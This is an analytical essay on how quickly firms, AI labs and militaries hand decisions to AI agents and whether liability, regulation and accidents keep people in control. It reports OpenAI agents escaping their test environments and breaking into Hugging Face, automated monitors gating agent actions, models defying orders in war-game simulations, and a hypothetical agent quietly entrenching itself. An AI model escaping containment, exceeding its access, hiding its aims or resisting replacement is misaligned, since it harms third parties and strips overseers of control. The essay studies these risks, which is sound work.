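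People who write free software, which most commercial products contain, generally disclaim all responsibility for it. AI companies' contracts leave much of the risk with business customers, and a company that builds an app with a coding agent can pass that risk on to its own users through the app's licence.

Companies would still save money by delegating much of their software work to AI if they had to pay for all the harm it caused. Suppose a change to a program costs $400 if a programmer makes it and $20 if an agent makes it and automatic tests check it. Suppose also that the agent's changes go wrong in 2 more cases out of every 100. The company saves money by using the agent as long as a bad change does less than $19,000 of damage on average. Most bad changes do far less than that, because someone notices the problem and restores the previous version. Bad changes to a payment system or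 to the code that protects passwords can do more damage, and tests are worse at finding security flaws than at finding features that don't work.

Protection depends more on the product than on the kind of work. An AI agent can rewrite a shopping site's code without a regulator's permission, but if it rewrites the code in a pacemaker, the manufacturer has to satisfy the FDA.

Software developers have delegated more to coding agents as the agents have improved. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and found that the value of the typical task, estimated from freelance job advertisements, rose by about 25% over the period. The share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show signs of a coding agent has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic's engineers released eight times as much code a day in the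 second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of it, according to The Decoder (2026), which adds that the real gain in productivity is unclear. More code may not mean more useful software, but the increase shows that delegation has met little resistance.

### AI companies' own research

An AI company needs no licence to use agents for its own research and has no customer to satisfy with that work. A failed experiment wastes the company's own computing power and usually harms nobody else. The company's rivals are also racing to build the next model. Conditions therefore favour delegation more in the development of more capable AI than in almost any other civilian work.

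The most direct measure of how far this has gone comes from Anthropic, which used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. On more than 90% of the work, including the 26%, Claude does at least large parts under close direction. Anthropic says Claude is not fully autonomous in any area it measured.

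Most of the remaining supervision is automated. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. It made more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked at least 21,000 actions. A separate system marked about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. This may be a sensible use of reviewers' limited time, since no team could read everything that 30,000 agents do. But safety then depends on the quality of the automated monitors, which outsiders can't easily test.

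METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's own index of results from many tests. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change and attributed most of it to AI. People still controlled the process and used AI largely as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

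Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate deserves much less weight than the 1.9 figure. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because METR's previous research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Even if the staff are right, finishing tasks 12 times faster won't make progress 12 times faster if researchers then have to wait for the same computers.

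Naam mentions another objection, from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending on research explains much of the acceleration but leave open how much AI contributed. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed key passages from METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons come from the competition on speed that gives AI development its low score.

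Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that the company appears to have crossed it. Anthropic promised its own analysis within weeks. Such a threshold can work as a brake, but the company writes it, decides whether it has been crossed, and can change the consequences of crossing it. In its May review, METR concluded that the earlier report did not adequately support Anthropic's claims about the risk from automated research.

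Outside evaluators have little formal power over public releases either. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around its safeguards after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the company had no obligation to listen to the institute. A model that stays inside the company avoids even this outside testing, and the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased.

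### The military

Armed forces can escape most of the costs in the delegation condition. American law generally lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not for combat in wartime. A contractor that builds a weapon to government-approved specifications also has a defence. Armed forces don't need an insurer's approval to launch a missile. People abroad whose relatives die in a mistaken strike may never learn that software chose the target, and few could sue if they did.

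The military also faces time pressure that other sectors don't. If a missile travelling at 800 metres a second appears 20 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 25 seconds to respond. An officer who needs ten seconds to assess each missile and approve a shot can deal with two missiles in that time, but not ten. In the delegation condition, a correct decision that arrives too late counts as an error, so the human error rate h rises towards 1 as attacks get faster. An AI that makes many mistakes can still be better than a person who can't respond in time. This is why navies have had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since around 1980.

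Automatic defences have also killed people on their own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust it. The crews supervised the weapon but had only seconds to decide whether it was wrong. Armies care about such errors because their own soldiers die from them, which makes unreliability the strongest brake on delegating military decisions to machines.

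Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It allows weapons that choose and attack targets without a person, but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define what is appropriate. Senior officials must review and approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attack are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

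The military gets half a point because this approval is official. But the department that wants the weapon also grants the approval, and it can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. A hospital, by contrast, can't waive the FDA's rules to catch up with its competitors.

AI suppliers can also refuse certain uses, but this has little effect if others will sell. In February 2026 Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current AI isn't reliable enough. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said limited such uses.

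Militaries will probably use AI mostly for information and planning before they let it decide when to fire. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services, in which AI would organise and interpret incoming information with increasing speed and autonomy. The programme also aims to include the systems for commanding nuclear forces. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a president with minutes to decide would depend heavily on what the software reported.

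Simulations give some reason for caution. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played the leaders of rival countries. All of them escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These were games with invented countries and no real consequences, and most of the models' choices were peaceful. Real planners would also not give a general-purpose chatbot control of nuclear weapons. The results are more relevant to AI that advises commanders, because a commander under pressure might follow a recommendation to escalate.

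Treaties could remove the fear of falling behind by slowing every country at once, but Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control isn't ready for this. Inspectors enforcing a Cold War missile treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. A software update can change whether a person has to approve a drone's attack, while leaving the drone physically identical. Negotiations would also take years, and the technology would change in the meantime.

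### What happened after the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a test of the low score for AI development. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI can find and exploit software flaws. It had reduced the safeguards on the main model involved. The agents chose their own methods, and nobody approved each step.

According to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026), the agents got out through a flaw in a server from which OpenAI downloads software packages, reached the open internet and found exposed passwords and keys. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents guessed that its platform might hold solutions to the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13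 July. A supervisor who spent 30 seconds on each would have needed 147 hours, so approving every step was not realistic. But OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own technical report showed the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

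The damage was modest for such an alarming event. Hugging Face said the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to tests of hacking ability, and did not affect its customers' other models or data. After the attack, OpenAI offered to invest $100 million in Hugging Face, but the talks failed and Nvidia bought the company instead.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
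| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' part in the attack |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report and describes stricter controls |
| September | Sam Altman slows the company's AI development |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent escapes its test environment |
| 25 September | OpenAI says it has paused training its most capable models |
| 28–29 September | Florida and the nonprofit LASST go to court over the agents |
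| Late September | OpenAI holds back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The lawsuits over the agents came too late to have started the slowdown. No regulator had ordered one, and Hugging Face had not demanded damages. OpenAI said it needed better safeguards, so the main cause seems to have been unreliability, meaning that agents don't stay where they are told to stay. Publicity probably contributed. According to The Pulse of NH, Altman wrote when he announced the slower pace that the world deserved confidence in how American AI companies behave. Fear of lawsuits may also have mattered, because a company can expect a lawsuit before it arrives. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its defence against LASST, now cites its slower development and the model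 it held back.

This brake came after the harm and didn't work smoothly. California says in its complaint that OpenAI detected the 20 September escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened. By then, OpenAI had already introduced the stricter controls it described in August.

The pause covered training of the most capable models, not everyday work with agents, and delegation within the company kept growing. OpenAI reports that daily agent use at the 90th percentile of users more than doubled between September and October, to $23,000 worth, compared with $2,400 for the median researcher. The time researchers recorded on safety also rose, by 77% between January and September, and the growth picked up after the intrusion. OpenAI seems to have responded by checking more while delegating more.

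The state lawsuits may have a larger effect later. California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety. A spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

California wants $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of those incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $400,000, about what 167 median OpenAI researchers spend on agents in a day. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, the penalty would be $88 million. Neither sum would make a company of OpenAI's size stop using agents. The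 state's other demands could cost far more. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a court to order changes to how the company works.

The 80 incidents also show how much accountability depends on whether anyone outside the company is affected. OpenAI had made only 27 of them public when California sued. In one alleged case, agents took over critical parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure with administrator-level access. That may be more worrying than the loss of five datasets because it involves control of the systems that run the agents, but there was no outside victim to complain.

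Many of the outside victims still lacked an easy legal claim. In May an attack on RubyGems, a registry of free software, involved hundreds of packages and forced the registry to stop accepting new users temporarily. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations that its agents affected them. Katie Nadro, a lawyer quoted by Infobae, said none of the reported incidents had led to a confirmed breach of regulated data belonging to third parties. Such a breach would trigger notification laws and probably claims from the people affected. Without one, a small organisation has to decide whether to sue OpenAI over a few days of cleaning up.

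### Where organisations use agents

If the scores are right, agents should be most common in software and rare in medicine and law. Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy is consistent with this. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that Anthropic customers' agents took, medicine and law for about 1% each, and finance and accounting for about 4%.

Customer service doesn't fit as well. It scores only 2.5, so agents should be common there, but it made up only about 2% of the actions. This may be partly because the study covered one company's customers, many of whom are programmers. The study also counted actions instead of decisions, and a coding agent may open files and run tests a hundred times to complete one job, whereas a service agent may look up one order and issue a refund.

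In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, about 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents somewhere, but no more than 10% said so for any single business function. Agents were most common in IT and in managing internal knowledge, which fits the table. By industry, respondents reported the most use in technology, in media and telecommunications, and in healthcare. Healthcare appears not to fit the table, but a survey like this counts a hospital that uses an agent to answer staff questions or follow up with insurers the same as one that lets an agent choose treatments, and the brakes apply mainly to choosing treatments.

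The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI at all. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) found that 18% of firms in the information sector, which includes software publishers, were using it in early 2024, compared with about 5% of all firms and 1.4% in construction. Use has grown a great deal since then, so only the order of the sectors is still informative. Construction firms used little AI because much of their work is physical, which a language model can't do, and not because of the seven tests. Low adoption in a sector can therefore mean that AI isn't useful there yet, and may be wrongly attributed to the brakes.

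Comparing the same task under different rules would be more informative. Programmers who work on medical devices and on shopping sites do much the same work and can use the same agents. If those working on devices let agents change code without review far less often, approval requirements would be a likely reason. None of these three surveys separates the two groups.

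## Whether slower delegation keeps humans in control

The last premise of the sceptical case is that people stay in control if they hand decisions over slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that institutions may absorb AI slowly but argues that this is evidence about the institutions rather than about AI. A hospital that takes ten years to let an AI discharge patients has still handed over that power, so control depends on what people did during those years and whether they can still take it back.

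### How long a reliability requirement lasts

Suppose firms refuse to delegate a task until an agent completes it 99% of the time. If the hazard rate is constant, the agent reaches that standard only when its 50% time horizon is 69 times the length of the task. For an eight-hour task, that means a horizon of 552 hours, or about 14 working weeks. But the horizon needs only 6.1 doublings to grow 69-fold.

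*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 figures, puts the growth in time horizons at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, and METR's original estimate was seven. The table shows how long an agent would take to go from 50% to 99% success on the same task. The falling-hazard case uses the hazard fitted earlier to Claude Mythos Preview and requires 8.9 doublings.

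| Horizon doubles every | Constant hazard | Falling hazard, k = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 22 months | 32 months |
| 4 months | 24 months | 35 months |
| 7 months | 43 months | 62 months |

Stricter reliability requirements add less time than one might expect. At the fastest rate, requiring 99.9% reliability instead of 99% adds a year under a constant hazard and about 17 months under the falling hazard.

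These estimates assume that the trend lasts, that the curve relating success to task length keeps its shape, and that benchmark results carry over to real work. Sceptics have reasons to doubt each of these assumptions.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The evidence for long tasks is also thin, because METR measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

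However, progress this year has been faster than even some close observers expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for a model released two and a half months after one with a horizon of about five hours. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

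Progress could also speed up further. If time horizons grew twice as fast, roughly the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, the 22 months would shrink to 11. The true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement. It saw no major obstacle to another year of progress but had little confidence in that conclusion.

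The shape of the curve is harder to defend because nobody has good measurements at 99%. If k were 0.6, close to what Hamilton found for most models, the wait at the fastest rate would be 37 months instead of 32.

Moving from benchmarks to real work probably adds more delay. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a task was done well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that even a hundredfold gap between forecasts and real work is only about seven doublings. The 33-fold gap he found at OpenAI would add five doublings, or 18 months, if it stayed constant as both horizons grew. The delay would be far longer if he were right that horizons grow much more slowly in real work.

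Combining the falling hazard with Naam's gap gives a wait of 50 months, a little over four years. The change will therefore take decades, as sceptics expect, only if the trend breaks or something other than unreliability delays it. Other causes of delay have been suggested. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a record score won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take a long time to reorganise around AI. But a firm that has been waiting for reliability will have one less reason to wait once AI is reliable, and liability may by then push it towards delegating.

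### A reliable system with the wrong aims

Liability, accountability and reliability requirements mostly respond to mistakes that somebody notices. Suppose a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent aims to make itself hard to replace, which its developer didn't intend. For three years it buys good parts cheaply and on time, but when two suppliers are equally good, it picks the one whose ordering system works only with the agent.

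Nobody has suffered a loss to sue over, and the insurer has no claims. A regulator that tested the agent would find excellent results. The manager responsible for purchasing sees nothing to refuse, and the agent makes fewer mistakes than the buyers it replaced. The delegation condition doesn't cover aims, so this agent does better under it than an honest one that makes slightly more errors.

An AI system doesn't have to be hostile to people to behave like this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that gaining resources or continuing to run could help a system with almost any task, so a system might pursue either without valuing it for its own sake. They add that this doesn't mean every capable AI would do so.

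An AI agent's long record of good work is weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems. If an agent makes 10,000 independent decisions without a serious error, its manager can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 3 in 10,000, but only for similar decisions. The manager learns little from that record about what the agent would do with control of the payroll, or when it could tell that nobody was watching. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them and today's methods of checking their aims to get worse, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

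Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that more research could settle it. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the risk from AI is more like the risk of nuclear war, which depends on how events unfold. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, delay is especially useful because it gives researchers time to find out whether the risk is real.

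A better reply here is that wrong aims often show up first as ordinary failures. An agent that aims only to finish its task will eventually break a rule that somebody cares about, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The developer then has a reason to fix the problem before giving the agent more important work.

This reply has real force. Ordinary accidents can lead developers to withdraw most misaligned systems and still leave the most dangerous ones in use. Suppose developers build 100 systems, ten of them misaligned, and withdraw eight of those ten after they visibly misbehave. Only two of the remaining 92 are misaligned, so the share falls from 10% to about 2%. But those two have passed every check, and firms will trust them as much as the other 90. Developers may also respond to a visible failure by training the system until the failure stops, which could correct its aims or merely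 teach it to hide them.

### When people can still take decisions back

Delegation could weaken human control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Courts, insurers and regulators mostly look at one decision, product or company at a time, and none of them is responsible for the combined effect. A thousand firms could each make a lawful, insured and approved decision to replace their managers with AI, and together leave people with much less influence over the economy.

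Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them, and they apply this argument to governments. A government funded by taxes on wages has to keep workers reasonably productive and content. One funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to workers. The economy could still grow quickly, so people would get no warning from the usual statistics.

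The natural reply is that people would still own the companies, elect the governments and have the legal right to reverse any of these decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegating decisions doesn't disempower people if they keep effective decision rights, can replace the AI, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. In their view, the loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it.

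California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 and the company's driverless cars came off the road within days, which shows that the power to suspend permits can work. San Francisco could manage without the cars because it still had human drivers, buses and Waymo. The decision would have been much harder if Cruise had carried most of the city's commuters and few residents still knew how to drive.

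Skills disappear gradually. Suppose a bank lets an AI decide its loans and moves its 200 loan officers to other jobs. If 15% of them leave each year and the bank trains nobody new, 89 remain after five years and 39 after ten. The board keeps its legal right to restore human decisions, but to use it after ten years it would need to rebuild the department. It couldn't easily hire officers from other banks if those banks had all done the same.

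The bank could protect itself by letting people decide 5% of applications. If a human decision costs $39 more than an AI one, as in the first section's example, this adds an average of $1.95 to each decision. That is a small cost for the protection it gives society, but none of the five brakes necessarily makes the bank do it. A bank that does it alone also bears a cost that its rivals avoid.

Votes are useful as long as governments depend on voters or feel bound by the result. Oil states are an imperfect comparison. Some of their governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens, and several of these give citizens little say. Norway stayed a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and it still taxes wages. Norway's case suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from, and that it helps to have them in place before the change.

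Ownership depends on knowing who the owner is. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an AI tax-filing service that keeps running and collecting fees after the record of its owner has disappeared. Nobody can easily tax its income, so it can undercut services with known owners. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly suggests that nobody would own agents that other agents create without being instructed to.

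Fagan answers that existing property law can handle the problem. If someone can trace the AI to its creator, the creator should generally own it. If nobody can, and it runs on rented cloud servers, the first person to gain access and take control should become the owner, with the government paying a bounty if the system isn't worth the effort. This would discourage people from abandoning AI systems to avoid tax. But it works only if somebody can find the system and get into it. Even then, a new owner who can't do without the AI's decisions gains income more than control.

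### Whether the brakes wear down or tighten

These brakes may weaken because careful firms have to compete with careless ones, whose costs can be much lower. In the earlier insurance example, a fully insured firm with a reviewer pays $126 a decision, including $100 for the errors that remain. Suppose a thinly funded rival drops the reviewer, buys no insurance and expects to pay for only a twentieth of the harm it causes. Its errors double, but each decision costs it only $11. The careful firm may lose its customers unless someone forces the rival to insure itself or prove that it can pay.

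Lenient jurisdictions create similar pressure, mostly for work that can be done elsewhere. A robotaxi company needs California's permission to carry passengers in San Francisco, however lenient Arizona's rules are. A company that writes software or trains AI models can do the work almost anywhere and sell the result in California.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms that profit from replacing people to spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion, which would bring them more profit and influence. They argue for this mechanism but don't document it. Colorado's retreat from its AI Act after xAI and the Justice Department sued fits their prediction. But lobbying isn't the only reason states weaken rules. Utah relaxed its prescribing rules partly because patients couldn't find doctors.

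Accidents have the opposite effect. Narayanan and Kapoor give historical examples, such as steamboats and mining, of industries that neglected safety until the law made them pay for accidents. They have some support from 2026, when OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls after the Hugging Face intrusion.

OpenAI did not rely less on agents as a result. It put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The company changed some of its methods between the two reports, so use may not have quadrupled, but it clearly grew. Anthropic's faster progress also continued after its chief executive publicly called for the industry to slow down.

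Accidents seem most likely to slow delegation when the damage is visible and everyone knows who caused it. Competition pushes companies to delegate all the time, even when there are no accidents. If a bank's staff slowly lose the ability to make lending decisions, there is no single event for investigators to study or for the press to report. The 2026 incidents are therefore better evidence that people will respond to escaped agents than that they will respond to a gradual loss of influence.

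### What the two camps would expect to see

Fast adoption wouldn't settle the argument between Kulveit and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor, because both expect a great deal of delegation eventually. Nor would economic growth, which both consider possible. Their arguments do imply different answers on other points:

| What to watch | Kulveit and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
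| Firms that control their AI carefully | Lose ground to firms that don't | Hold their own, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes |
| Rules after an accident | Weaken again as firms use their wealth to influence governments | Get stricter until firms bear the cost of the harm |
| Human work | Earns a share of national income that falls towards zero | Continues, with more of it spent controlling AI |
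| Decisions that people want back | Become too costly to take back | Stay within the reach of people and their institutions |

Labour's share of income is the easiest of these to measure, and a long, steep fall would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But such a fall would take years to show up clearly, and by then people might have lost many of the skills needed to reverse course.

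An earlier sign would be whether the people who supervise AI improve its decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the computer, which they attribute to speed. In many other fields, they think, chance limits how well anyone can do, so people already perform close to the best possible level. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points to a counterexample in biology that speed doesn't explain. People's methods for predicting protein shapes levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

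Firms could collect this evidence now by recording what happens when a supervisor overrules an AI. If the supervisors are usually right, jobs controlling AI may give people real influence, as Narayanan and Kapoor hope. If overruling the AI usually makes the result worse, firms will have good reason to ignore their supervisors, who could then have very little control even if there are millions of them.

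The most direct test of whether humans are still in control would be to try taking a decision back from AI. A regulator could ask a bank to run its lending without AI for a week, much as companies practise recovering from a power failure. If the bank could handle only a tenth of its normal lending, its directors' legal power to return to human decisions would be nearly useless at short notice.

### Using the time

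A position between the two camps is that delay can be very valuable, but only if people use the time. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt it. They acknowledge that there is no common scale for measuring the two, but the comparison is still useful. If control improves more slowly than AI does, people can be in a worse position at the end of a delay than at the start.

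This is a particular danger with the five brakes because they slow the use of AI much more than its development. Suppose the brakes make hospitals wait three years before they let an AI discharge patients. If time horizons kept growing tenfold a year, the systems on sale by then would have horizons a thousand times as long. A hospital that spent those years testing one model would have learned mostly about an obsolete product. Detailed logs, trained staff and a tested way of switching the AI off would still be useful with the newer systems, though.

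Pachocki's proposal connects delay to a specific result. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on the logarithmic scale, and OpenAI saw major advances in mathematics and hacking once its models fell below 0.8. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects more abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7 but can't say what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

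Pachocki wants the leading companies to agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of trouble. Unlike a lawsuit or an insurance exclusion, such a limit would apply to development and set what companies must achieve before going further. It would also depend on competitors keeping their word. Pachocki expects AI to help with the safety work, but probably not fast enough to keep up with an acceleration in capabilities that he thinks could begin as soon as 2027.

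Others doubt that there is time for this. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reports a prediction by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. If he is right, it matters little whether accountants resist delegation for another 22 months, because the danger would come from inside the AI companies, where the brakes are weakest. thezvi thinks superintelligence could arrive in 2027 but considers it less likely than not, and warns against plans that depend on either outcome.

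Outsiders can't easily judge how much time they have. The passages Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation. OpenAI published its perplexity scores, although they give competitors a clearer view of its progress. A regulator deciding whether there is time for a three-year trial needs this kind of information, but at present each company decides how much to release.
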